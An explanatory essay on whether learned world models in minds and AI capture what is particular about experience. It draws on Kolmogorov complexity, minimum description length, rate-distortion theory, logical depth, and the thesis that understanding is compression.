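# Can learned internal models capture what matters about experience? Representation and particularity in minds and AI

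## What is the dispute about?

An internal model is a structure inside a mind or a machine that represents some part of the world and can be used to predict what that part will do. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea, and many of them hold that understanding the world essentially means having learned a compact model of how it regularly behaves. Critics answer that such a model captures what many situations have in common but leaves out what is unique to each, which is sometimes what matters. The dispute is about what human thinking is and whether an AI system with an excellent model of the world would thereby understand the world.

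Both sides need to explain cases like this invented one. A nurse is looking after a man on his third day of antibiotics for pneumonia. She has seen several hundred such patients and knows that by the third day the fever has usually come down, breathing is easier, and the patient is tired and starting to want food. His chart fits this pattern. But yesterday he grumbled about the tea and asked her for help with a crossword, and today the tea has gone cold, the newspaper is still folded, and he keeps smoothing the same corner of the sheet with his left hand. She calls the doctor, even though all his readings are in range.

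The nurse knows a pattern about third days that holds across many cases, so she can predict one case from others. A defender of internal models will say that her unease also comes from a model, one she had of this man from yesterday, and that today he departed from it. A critic will say that she noticed because she was attending to him and not to a summary of him. They can agree about whether she should have called, but they disagree about what she was doing when she noticed.

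### From Craik's small-scale model to AI

An internal model is a structured set of representations that its owner uses to predict or simulate part of the world. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) illustrates error with scrub jays that are mistaken about where their food stores are. An onlooker can count a tree's rings to learn its age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The nurse's expectation that the fever has dropped is a representation because it is about the fever, might be false, and affects what she checks.

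The modern form of the idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) starts from the fact that thought can predict events, and breaks prediction into three processes. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols by reasoning, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. The engineer can therefore predict a collapse without a real bridge falling down. Craik observed that some machines do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rose and fell as the tide does at a given place. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, and the similarity only has to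 hold in the aspects under consideration. Models are useful because they are cheap, quick and convenient, which is why the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* worked with a small ship in a tank.

Craik hypothesised that nervous systems model the outside world. On his account, an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to a situation before it arises. He wrote that any working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere, either by lacking a property of the thing modelled or by having one that the thing lacks. He also proposed that symbolism, meaning the capacity of one process to parallel another, is the essential feature of thought, though he allowed that a mind might not work only in this way.

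Early AI researchers built internal models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that could answer whether a pyramid can support a block because its makers had given it a model of a small world of blocks. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". The idea revived with deep neural networks, which build internal approximations of their surroundings through training. Since then, the question has been what learned models retain of experience.

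In AI, a world model is an internal model that tracks objects, their states and how those states change. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) give essentially this definition in *Beyond World Models* and add that the field has no agreed one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses a street scene to show what such a model is good for. A driver who sees some people and a dog near a crossing can immediately guess why they are behaving as they are, predict what they will do next, and answer questions about things that have not happened, such as what a loud honk would do.

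Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to make the notion precise enough to test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room. A camera, which they write as a function $\alpha$, turns the room into images; the first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the images into internal activations; and a read-out, $g$, turns the activations into a position on a floor plan, $M$. The network contains a world model if this chain arrives at the same place as a direct simplification $\varphi_1$ of the room into the plan:

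$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Both the simplification and the read-out have to be simple functions, because otherwise a sufficiently complex read-out could find a "model" in almost any network. They also ask whether an equally simple function could have extracted the plan straight from the images, since in that case containing the plan would not mean the network had learned anything. Their definition is weaker than Gupta and Pruthi's in one respect, because it requires the network to represent the current state of the world but not how actions change it. The simplification, $\varphi_1$, matters most here because it leaves out details such as the colour of the sofa, which the vacuum cleaner doesn't need in order to steer.

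Usage of the term "world model" is looser outside such papers. An April 2026 report in Mint distinguishes three programmes: video generators such as Google's Project Genie, which produces a world that a user can explore; complete three-dimensional environments, which Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs builds; and the more abstract predictive systems that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, favours. Some people also claim that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, already contain world models. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training one amounts to learning a world model. Fei-Fei Li disagrees, and calls LLMs "wordsmiths in the dark". Quanta Magazine reports a further concern, that LLMs learn separate rules of thumb that don't form a coherent whole. The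 argument below starts from the assumption that the AI system has a good world model and concerns what would still be missing, so it does not depend on who is right about LLMs.

### The argument in six steps

1. A learned model keeps regularities.
2. Minds also attend to what is particular to the situation in front of them.
3. Some of what is particular is incompressible: it has no description much shorter than itself.
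4. Some of that incompressible remainder matters to what a person thinks or does.
5. Representations are therefore tools that thought uses, and not what thought consists of.
6. So an AI system with a good world model may still not understand the world.

No single text appears to state all six. The steps come from authors with different purposes, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

The claim that learned models keep regularities comes largely from people who build them. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is the clearest case. In the version that plans a robot's movements in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), an encoder turns the current observation into a set of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor takes that embedding and a proposed action and estimates the embedding of the next observation. Training reduces the difference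 between this estimate and the embedding of the actual next observation. The system never has to reconstruct the scene, so the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes designs of this family as discarding whatever they cannot predict in the embedding. It treats this as a strength because texture and lighting would otherwise use up capacity needed for reasoning and action. Prediction alone does not limit how much the encoder discards. If the encoder gave every observation the same embedding, prediction would be perfect but the embedding would be worthless, so the robot planner's training objective includes a separate term to prevent this.

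*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) extends the point to minds in general, arguing that a creature with finite attention and memory must discard most of what it observes before it can infer anything. The paper treats this as a condition of cognition, not a defect in it. Both sides can therefore accept that models discard information. Both should also set aside cases where a model misses something because it was never recorded. The report in Mint mentions fish rotting in a broken freezer at the back of a shop, where no camera points. A model trained on the shop's footage would miss the freezer, but the six-step argument is about things that were fully in view and that the model dropped in learning.

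The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist makes the boldest statement of the case for attention to the particular in his First Things essay, *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*. He writes that the left hemisphere of the brain sees what is familiar, general and abstract, as a map does, and that a map is useful because it leaves almost everything out. The right hemisphere sees what is fresh and unique. He adds that every human situation is unique, so moral decisions cannot be reduced to calculation, and that AI replicates the functions of the left hemisphere. The essay covers most of the six steps, but it is a polemic and never argues that the unique part resists compression. It also relies on a theory of the hemispheres that McGilchrist has to defend against the charge that it is a debunked myth. The six-step argument can do without this theory, since it requires people to have both kinds of attention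 but does not depend on where in the brain they occur.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith comes at least as close, by a different argument. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Smith compares the world to a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how much detail one counts, and there may be no fact about whether a given outcrop has risen far enough to be one. Smith concludes that reality is far richer than any scheme of clear concepts can capture, and insists that this is a fact about the world and not about human feelings. This claim is looser than incompressibility, a technical notion from information theory that concerns the length of the shortest description. Smith's verdict on AI is harsher than step 6. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise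 of AI*, quotes him as holding that no existing or proposed approach will lead to genuine intelligence, which requires "'getting up out' of internal representations" and being committed to the world itself. His main reason is that nothing matters to these systems, which is a different complaint from saying that they have lost information.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traces the idea that unforeseen situations matter to action to Descartes. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to handle everything that happens in life.

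Step 5 claims both that representations are tools and that thought does not consist of representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defends something like the first claim when it favors world models as maps for action over world models as mirrors of nature. On this view, a good representation captures the differences that matter for the system's goals, and the world models of a bat and a bee can differ without either being more correct. Craik accepted the first claim and denied the second. He valued models for their convenience but still considered symbolism the essence of thought. Defending step 5 therefore requires showing more than that representations are useful and selective, and it means entering a long dispute among cognitive scientists over how much of cognition needs representations at all.

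LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, has the ambition that step 6 targets. It says that it aims to build systems that "understand the world", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Gupta and Pruthi deny that having a world model amounts to human-level understanding, but their argument doesn't use steps 2 to 5. Their examples, such as grasping why a mathematical proof takes the course it does, have little to do with unique situations. They also say explicitly that they are not claiming AI cannot understand.

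### Three senses of "particular"

The word "particular" can mean at least three things in this argument, and the nurse's patient has all of them.

Unique detail is information about one situation that no known pattern predicts. A patient's left hand going over the same corner of the sheet is a candidate. To prove the argument's point with this example, one would have to show that the gesture falls under no pattern, which is more than showing that this nurse knew of none. If it turned out to be a common early sign of delirium, a model trained on enough patients would contain it as a regularity. One would also have to show that the gesture still bears on what the nurse ought to do. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a detail is usually useful to a nurse as a sign of something, and signs depend on patterns.

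He is also a particular individual. Suppose a perfect copy of him lay in the next bed, with the same readings, the same cold tea and the same restless hand. More detail would not help the nurse tell them apart, yet she promised to ring this man's daughter. Smith gives a similar case, in which a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the command runs, so the file goes to the wrong one. In Smith's diagnosis, as Keer quotes it, the machine cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular object that happens to fit it. A proof about this kind of particularity would have to address how a thought comes to be about one thing and not another that fits the same description. Compression has little to do with it, since a message as short as "him", with a glance at the right bed, is enough to pick out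 the man.

There is also felt character, which is what it is like to undergo an experience. The man feels short of breath and perhaps frightened, and the nurse senses that something is wrong. The proof would have to show that even a complete account of his body and behaviour leaves felt character out. Adding more detail would not show this, because felt character and detail vary separately. Yetter-Chappell argues in *Low-Res Consciousness* that experiences can be radically sparse, so that something could look coloured without looking any particular colour. If that is possible, an experience may have a felt character but very little in it to compress. Conversely, the random flicker in the last digit of the man's oxygen reading is full of detail that no pattern predicts, but it has no felt character.

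The six-step argument works only if "particular" means the same thing from step 2 to step 6. "Incompressible" best fits unique detail. Smith's USB stick example is about identity, and McGilchrist seems to mean felt character when he writes that the right hemisphere is in touch with experience itself. If an author shows that the movements of the patient's hand have no short description, but then explains why they matter by pointing to how frightened the patient feels, the author has switched from unique detail to felt character between steps 3 and 4.

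## What does it mean to call a feature of a situation incompressible?

Step 3 of the argument holds that part of what is particular about a situation has no description much shorter than itself. Information theorists can say exactly what this means, provided that someone first turns the situation into a string of 0s and 1s, for example by filming the nurse's patient and adding his chart. A description of the string is then a computer program that prints it and stops. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published the idea in 1965. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, defines it in essentially this way:

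$$C(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $x$ is the string, $p$ is a program of length $|p|$, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. A string is incompressible when $C(x)$ is close to the length of $x$.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly contains the whole string plus an instruction to print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and can be partly compressed. The digits of π look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can compute as many of them as anyone wants.

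The length of a program depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. For long strings, then, the choice of language hardly matters. The length depends far more on how the situation is recorded. A sharper camera produces more bits, many of them sensor noise, while the chart alone leaves out the cold tea. A result about incompressibility applies to the recording, so anyone who extends it to the situation must also argue that the recording represents the situation fairly.

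### Why inspection cannot settle it

Most strings are incompressible because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program that saves more than $k$ bits. For $k = 10$, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Shen gives the example of software advertised as shrinking every sufficiently long file by at least a tenth, which no program can do losslessly.

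It doesn't follow that most situations are incompressible. A film of a hospital ward is a very unusual string that compresses well because each frame looks much like the one before. But the physicist Charles Bennett points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that a shortest program is itself incompressible, give or take a few bits, because otherwise a still shorter one would exist. Any situation of some complexity therefore leaves an incompressible residue after full compression, which makes step 3 nearly trivial. This residue includes the regularities, written in their shortest form, as well as whatever they fail to predict, so incompressibility alone doesn't identify the unique detail.

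There is also no general method for calculating a string's complexity. The obvious way is to run every program up to the string's own length and pick the shortest one that prints it, but some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Other methods fail too. Suppose someone had a program that calculated the complexity of any string. They could build it into a second program that goes through strings in order until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and prints it. The second program needs the calculator, a few lines of instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If these total less than a million bits, the second program prints a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator cannot exist. If the calculator is too long for this to work with one million, a larger number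 will do, since numbers grow much faster than the space needed to write them.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that we can still estimate complexity from above. Running programs for longer gives estimates that fall towards the true value, but in general no one can tell when they have reached it. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Shen describes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's result that every formal theory whose theorems are all true has a limit beyond which it cannot prove a lower bound on any specific string's complexity. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and computer. The sequence produced by a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000 bits, but no proof of this for that particular sequence exists in standard arithmetic or set theory.

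A defender of internal models can prove that the film of the ward is compressible by finding a short program that reproduces it. But a critic can't prove that the film contains something incompressible by studying it, however rich the scene looks, because failing to find a pattern doesn't show that there is none. The critic's best option is to argue from how the scene came about. Bennett notes that one can prove that coin tossing yields incompressible strings with high probability, even though one can't prove that a particular string is incompressible. The critic would need to make a similar argument about the process that moves the patient's hand.

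Vitányi's more practical solution is to assume that natural data contain no hidden pattern like the one behind the digits of π, and consist mainly of regularities that a good compressor finds. The size of the compressed file is then close to the true complexity. This assumption seems reasonable for a film of a ward, but a compressor with no information about delirium could still miss a regularity in the hand.

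### Separating the pattern from the rest

To discuss what a learned model keeps, one needs to divide a description into the model and everything else. The two-part code does this. It is the earliest version of the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between explanations of data, and it selects the hypothesis $H$ that gives the data $D$ the smallest total:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

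The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. An elaborate hypothesis costs more to state but leaves less to add. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, then $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so that likely events are cheap to report and surprising ones are expensive. Grünwald equates learning with finding regularity, and therefore with compression. (Whether understanding is compression too is a further question.)

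A coin that lands heads 90% of the time might come up heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Without a model, recording the flips takes 1,000 bits, one per flip. Stating the bias takes only about 5 bits, because 1,000 flips are enough to tell apart only about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, settings of the bias, and choosing one of 32 takes 5 bits. Once the bias is known, each head takes about 0.15 bits to record and each tail about 3.32. The 900 heads take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, so recording which flips were tails takes 469 bits. The whole record now takes about 474 bits, and the pattern, which is the coin's bias, accounts for roughly 1% of them.

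The exact split between pattern and remainder depends on the code. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, study a code that first gives the exact number of heads and then the particular arrangement. Their formulas give about 10 bits for the count and 464 for the arrangement, so the total stays at about 474. The split moves by a few bits, but the remainder still makes up almost all of the total. The split is harder to define for neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a two-part code for a network has to store its parameters to some chosen precision, and this choice affects the balance between the two parts.

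The 5 bits are worth keeping because they also apply to the next 1,000 flips, whereas the 469 bits don't help predict any other flip and so are purely unique detail. But this detail is unique only relative to a model. On the minimum description length view, noise is whatever remains once the model is given, and Grünwald stresses that no one can rule out a different model under which the same data compress well. If the tails fall on every tenth flip, for example, a slightly longer model predicts them all, and the 469 bits are no longer needed.

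### What a compact model can leave out

An incompressible detail can still be represented. A computer can store the list of tails, and a program can print any string by containing it in full, which is why no string's complexity much exceeds its length. Suppose the nurse has promised to ring her patient's daughter. No pattern she knows will give her the daughter's phone number, and a number with one wrong digit is useless, so she writes it down. The number is a small but clear case for step 4, since it is a unique detail that matters to what she does. It doesn't support step 5, because the digits on her notepad are a representation. Incompressibility limits what a compact model can hold, but a system that also has plenty of storage can keep both the pattern and the exceptions.

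Much of what is incompressible is not worth storing. Coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, treats it as a measure of randomness, not organisation. He says a genome contains many "frozen accidents", choices that evolution could equally have made differently. This is why proteins that apparently do the same job in different species differ by several per cent. Such accidents can still be informative, because two cells from opposite ends of one animal share them, which is evidence of a common origin.

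Bennett's example suggests that the digits of the phone number matter, unlike noise, because the telephone network holds the same digits, so something else in the world depends on them. As far as anyone knows, nothing depends on the flicker in the last digit of the patient's oxygen reading. Someone defending step 4 has to say what depends on the detail in question, and pointing out that the detail is unpredictable isn't enough.

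Which details a record can do without varies with what the record is for. Lossy compression shortens a description by discarding detail for good, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how short the result can be. The user first chooses a distortion measure $d(x, \hat{x})$, a number that expresses how bad it is to be left with the version $\hat{x}$ when the original was $x$. The fewest bits that keep the average distortion down to a level $D$ are then:

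$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D} I(X; \hat{X})$$

The quantity $I(X; \hat{X})$ is the number of bits of information the shortened version carries about the original. The minimum is taken over every way of producing shortened versions, $p(\hat{x} \mid x)$, that keeps expected distortion within the limit.

In the coin example, suppose every wrongly reported flip is equally bad. If the user can accept errors on 5% of the flips, the bits needed fall from 469 to about 183. At 10% they fall to zero, because reporting "all heads" every time gets only 100 flips wrong. A gambler who wins a pound for each head needs only the total, which 10 bits can record without error. Someone who has bet on flip 613 needs only one bit, the result of that flip, but the gambler's record doesn't contain it.

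Rate-distortion theory assumes that someone has already chosen a distortion measure. A robot vacuum cleaner's floor plan can safely leave out the colour of the sofa until its owner asks it to clean under the red one. A learner has to decide what to discard before it knows what it will need, and this gives critics of internal models a better argument than incompressibility does. Suppose a patient with pneumonia usually does the newspaper crossword. A record designed around pneumonia would have left this out yesterday, when it had no bearing on his illness, but it became important today, when he didn't open the newspaper. The argument holds even though the detail is compressible, since "he likes crosswords" is short and describes a habit. A learner can often keep more than its present purpose requires, but this takes space, and someone still has to find the crossword among everything else when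 it starts to matter.

### Is experience "algorithmically incompressible"?

Chiang (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, applies the technical term to an entire upbringing. Ana Alvarado has spent years raising Jax, a "digient", one of a line of digital creatures that learn from their owners and were sold as pets. The software they run on is obsolete, and she asks a maker of household robots to pay for moving them to a new platform. One of its researchers objects that raising a genius this way would take generations. Ana reflects that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to create, and that "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Gizmodo's *Ted Chiang redefines how everybody will write about artificial intelligence* quotes the passage as a summary of the book. The passage gives Ana's thoughts just after her pitch has gone badly, so nobody in the story argues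 for the claim.

Ana's point about time is that nobody can shorten the process of gaining experience, but the literal meaning of "incompressible" doesn't support it. A record of a million coin tosses is incompressible, yet a computer that has the record can print it at once. A recording of twenty years of mornings would surely compress a good deal, because mornings repeat themselves. (Chiang's later comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG is about lossy compression, which is a separate matter.) Two other concepts come closer to Ana's point.

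Bennett describes logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. In his 2012 post, he defines an object as $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps is compressible by at least $s$ bits. Any faster way to produce a deep object builds in extra assumptions that a longer computation would have derived. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because copying them out is fast and no shorter program is available. The second million digits of π could be deep, though no one has proved it. The known short program for them is slow, and a fast program that stores the digits is almost a million digits longer than it needs to be.

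Bennett also gives a "slow growth law", according to which a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This is close to Ana's claim that there are no shortcuts.

The other concept is computational irreducibility, a property of processes. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram contrasts an idealised planet, whose future position can be calculated from a formula, with certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. For some of these automata, finding the outcome appears to require tracing every step. Irreducibility has little to do with incompressibility, because the state of such an automaton after a billion steps can be described very briefly by the rule, the starting row and the number of steps, even though there may be no quick way to work it out.

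Depth and irreducibility don't always occur together. A rock may contain evidence of great age, but if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly, Bennett would not call it deep. He also describes an automaton whose state grows deeper at first but, after an extremely long run, becomes shallow again because the traces of its history have disappeared. For Jax, irreducibility would mean that nobody could find out how he would turn out without going through his upbringing step by step, while depth would mean that the adult Jax shows evidence of a long computation that no concise recipe could skip.

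Neither concept supports Ana's claim that the process must take twenty years. Bennett counts computational steps, which a faster computer completes sooner. In Chiang's story, the company runs newborn digients at high speed, so that their first few months take about a week, and slows them to real time only when they are ready to learn language from people. The pace of their human teachers limits the speed of the rest of their upbringing. Both concepts also concern one exact outcome, whereas Ana denies that anyone could assemble even an "equivalent" set of heuristics in less time. A different mind with equally good judgement might have a much shorter history. Defending her claim would require showing that every mind with that much common sense is deep in Bennett's sense, and neither Bennett nor Wolfram shows this.

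The slow growth law also allows something deep to be produced quickly from something already deep. Bennett's example is a bottle of sterile nutrient solution. It will not produce life in any reasonable time, but a single bacterium will soon fill it with descendants, because the bacterium brings nearly all of the complexity. An AI system that learns from people's writing may benefit similarly from the years they spent learning. The law doesn't rule this out, but whether writing carries enough of what those people learned is an open question.

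Copying a trained system is the extreme case of starting from something deep. According to Bennett, replicating an object barely changes its depth, so the fact that a system can be copied quickly doesn't refute the claim that the original took a long computation. But that computation is needed only once. After someone has spent twenty years on the first Jax, making another takes only as long as copying a file. The copy also includes every unique detail of his life, even though no one has worked out which ones mattered.

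Chiang makes this point in the next paragraph, where Ana concedes that anyone could duplicate a digient endlessly. She adds that each copy "would still have lived a lifetime" and would deserve some respect for it. Logical depth supports part of her claim, since each copy contains the evidence of a lifetime. But a second printing of a diary contains the same evidence of a life as the first, though only one person lived it. Whether a copy of Jax has lived his life or only inherited a record of it is a question about individual identity, and perhaps about felt character. Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth cannot help answer it, because Jax and his copy are the same string at the moment of copying.

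Copies of a digient stop being the same as soon as they have different experiences. The researcher who objects that raising a genius would take generations once bought a copy of the same infant Jax himself. He named it Fitz and ran it for a year before deciding that this kind of digient was the wrong approach. Ana realises that somewhere in storage there is a baby Jax who knows the researcher as his owner.

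## Is understanding the same as compression?

Grünwald equates learning with compression, and some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers equate understanding with it too. If they are right, we can store an incompressible detail but not understand it, however much it matters. An AI system that compressed its experience well and stored the rest would then have all the understanding that a human mind has.

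### The identity thesis

The slogan "comprehension is compression" comes from *Epistemology as Information Theory* (Chaitin, 2005). Chaitin starts with Leibniz's observation in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that if laws can be arbitrarily complex, the notion of a law becomes empty, because there is always a law. Chaitin treats a theory as a program that calculates the facts. A program about as long as the facts can always print them, but it explains nothing. In his view, a theory therefore succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts, and the number of bits saved measures how well someone understands them.

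Some facts can't be compressed. Chaitin's example is the binary digits of a number he calls Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. He describes these digits as true for no reason simpler than themselves. He also concedes that any system of the world works by "omitting everything that doesn't fit within its vision". His argument shows that explanation needs compression, because a theory as long as its data explains nothing, but it doesn't show that every compression explains something.

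*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives a philosophical version of the thesis. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. A seasoned logician remembers a few rules and strategies and can rebuild the proof from them. Wilkenfeld holds that being in the logician's position is understanding, not just a result of it. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. In a logic exam, for example, it is not useful to know which fonts the textbook uses. Wilkenfeld's definition therefore includes a judgement about what matters, which Chaitin's count of bits does not.

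*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea to beauty and curiosity. On Schmidhuber's account, data become more beautiful to an observer who is learning to compress them, and they are interesting only while the compression is improving. Pure noise never becomes interesting because no one can learn to compress it.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The AI version of the thesis depends on a result from information theory that anyone who can predict data well can also store them in few bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates one method for doing this, arithmetic coding, with the message "AIXI". The encoder starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its probability. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the numbers from 0 to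 0.45. The encoder keeps this interval and divides it among the possible second letters. After an A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, and its share runs from 0.09 to 0.36. Two more letters narrow the interval further. The encoder then writes down the seven binary digits needed to single out the final interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every letter.

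A likely letter hardly narrows the interval, and a wide interval takes few digits to single out. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, so the length of the code in bits is, give or take one or two,

$$-\sum_{i} \log_2 P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the symbol at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Engineers minimise this same quantity when they train an LLM to predict the next piece of text, so they are also training a compressor. The reverse works too. An ordinary file compressor can make predictions if one treats the continuation that adds least to the file's length as the most likely.

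In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM trained mainly on text, could compress images and sound. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. Llama 2, a smaller LLM, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed text and the model together were 14 times the size of the original. By Chaitin's standard, the model is a theory much longer than its facts, and it would save space only over far more data.

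In 2005, Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, analyzed the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff had proposed in the 1960s. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. However long the data, compressing it with this predictor takes at most $\ell$ bits more than compressing it with the predictions of any single $\ell$-bit program. No computer can run the ideal predictor, but it shows that perfect prediction and perfect compression are equivalent.

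*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sets out Ilya Sutskever's argument that good compression requires understanding. He holds that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that predicts text well enough must have worked out the reality behind it. In his example, a network predicting the culprit in a detective story has to grasp the facts, lies and motives in that particular plot, and a stock guess like "the butler" isn't enough.

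The incentive to understand is weaker than the example suggests. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a network that never solves the mystery needs three bits to encode the culprit's name. At the rate Llama 2 achieved on Wikipedia, a novel of half a million characters takes about 356,000 bits, so predicting the name would shorten the code by less than 0.001%. (Knowing the culprit would probably save a few more bits elsewhere in the book.) Sutskever means compressing "really well", and at the limit even three bits matter. But short of that limit, a network can compress excellently without working out what readers most want to know.

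### The case for forgetting

Arithmetic coding is lossless, so the link between prediction and compression gives no reason to forget anything. People who think that understanding requires forgetting often cite Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes, the Memorious", in which a youth falls from a horse, hits his head, and from then on remembers every experience, however minute. The details overwhelm him, and he shuts himself away in the dark. *Machine Learning and the Platonic Ideal of Rocky* (Horgan, 2026) quotes the key line: "To think is to forget a difference, to generalize, to abstract." Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, a neuroscientist whom Horgan interviewed in 2005, thinks the story shows what would happen to people who lost the capacity for compression.

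Borges's story about Funes makes it plausible that a mind with nothing but details could hardly think. But Funes both forgets nothing and can't generalise, and nothing in the story proves that the first must cause the second. Wilkenfeld has memorised the multiplication table up to 12, but he still understands multiplication, because he could rebuild the table by repeated addition. He adds that his account allows even God to understand things, since a mind with unlimited room can hold both the compressed version and the full one.

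The risk of overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of a sample for a pattern, is a better argument for forgetting. Wilkenfeld gives the example of 22 scattered points that roughly follow a simple curve. A much more complicated curve could pass closer to all of them, but it would predict the next point badly. This is a reason to keep accidents out of the predictive model, but keeping a separate list of them would do no harm. Wilkenfeld also makes a concession that matters for anything that happens only once. He accepts that if someone wants to understand only these 22 points, the complicated curve gives more understanding than the simple one with a list of its errors.

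### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who also makes Brahe's catalogue much shorter, by rewriting it in shorthand. Both have compressed the same data, but only Kepler has advanced our understanding of the planets. If understanding were simply compression, a clever enough shorthand would provide as much understanding as Kepler's laws.

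Queloz and Beckmann explain the difference by asking what structure each compression exploits. The shorthand exploits regularities in Brahe's notation, so it may work on other texts in that notation, but it can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler's laws exploit regularities in how planets move. An LLM might likewise have learned the structure of the world that people write about, or only the structure of their writing. What it learned about writing can also be shallow or deep, since grammar is a deeper pattern than which words tend to follow each other.

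On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model, in Craik's sense, of how its parts depend on one another. The model makes the domain less surprising, and whatever it predicts doesn't need separate storage. Compression therefore follows from understanding, as its "representational shadow". A shorter model isn't always better. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both", but this smaller vocabulary makes nearly every statement longer. For example, "A or B" becomes $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$.

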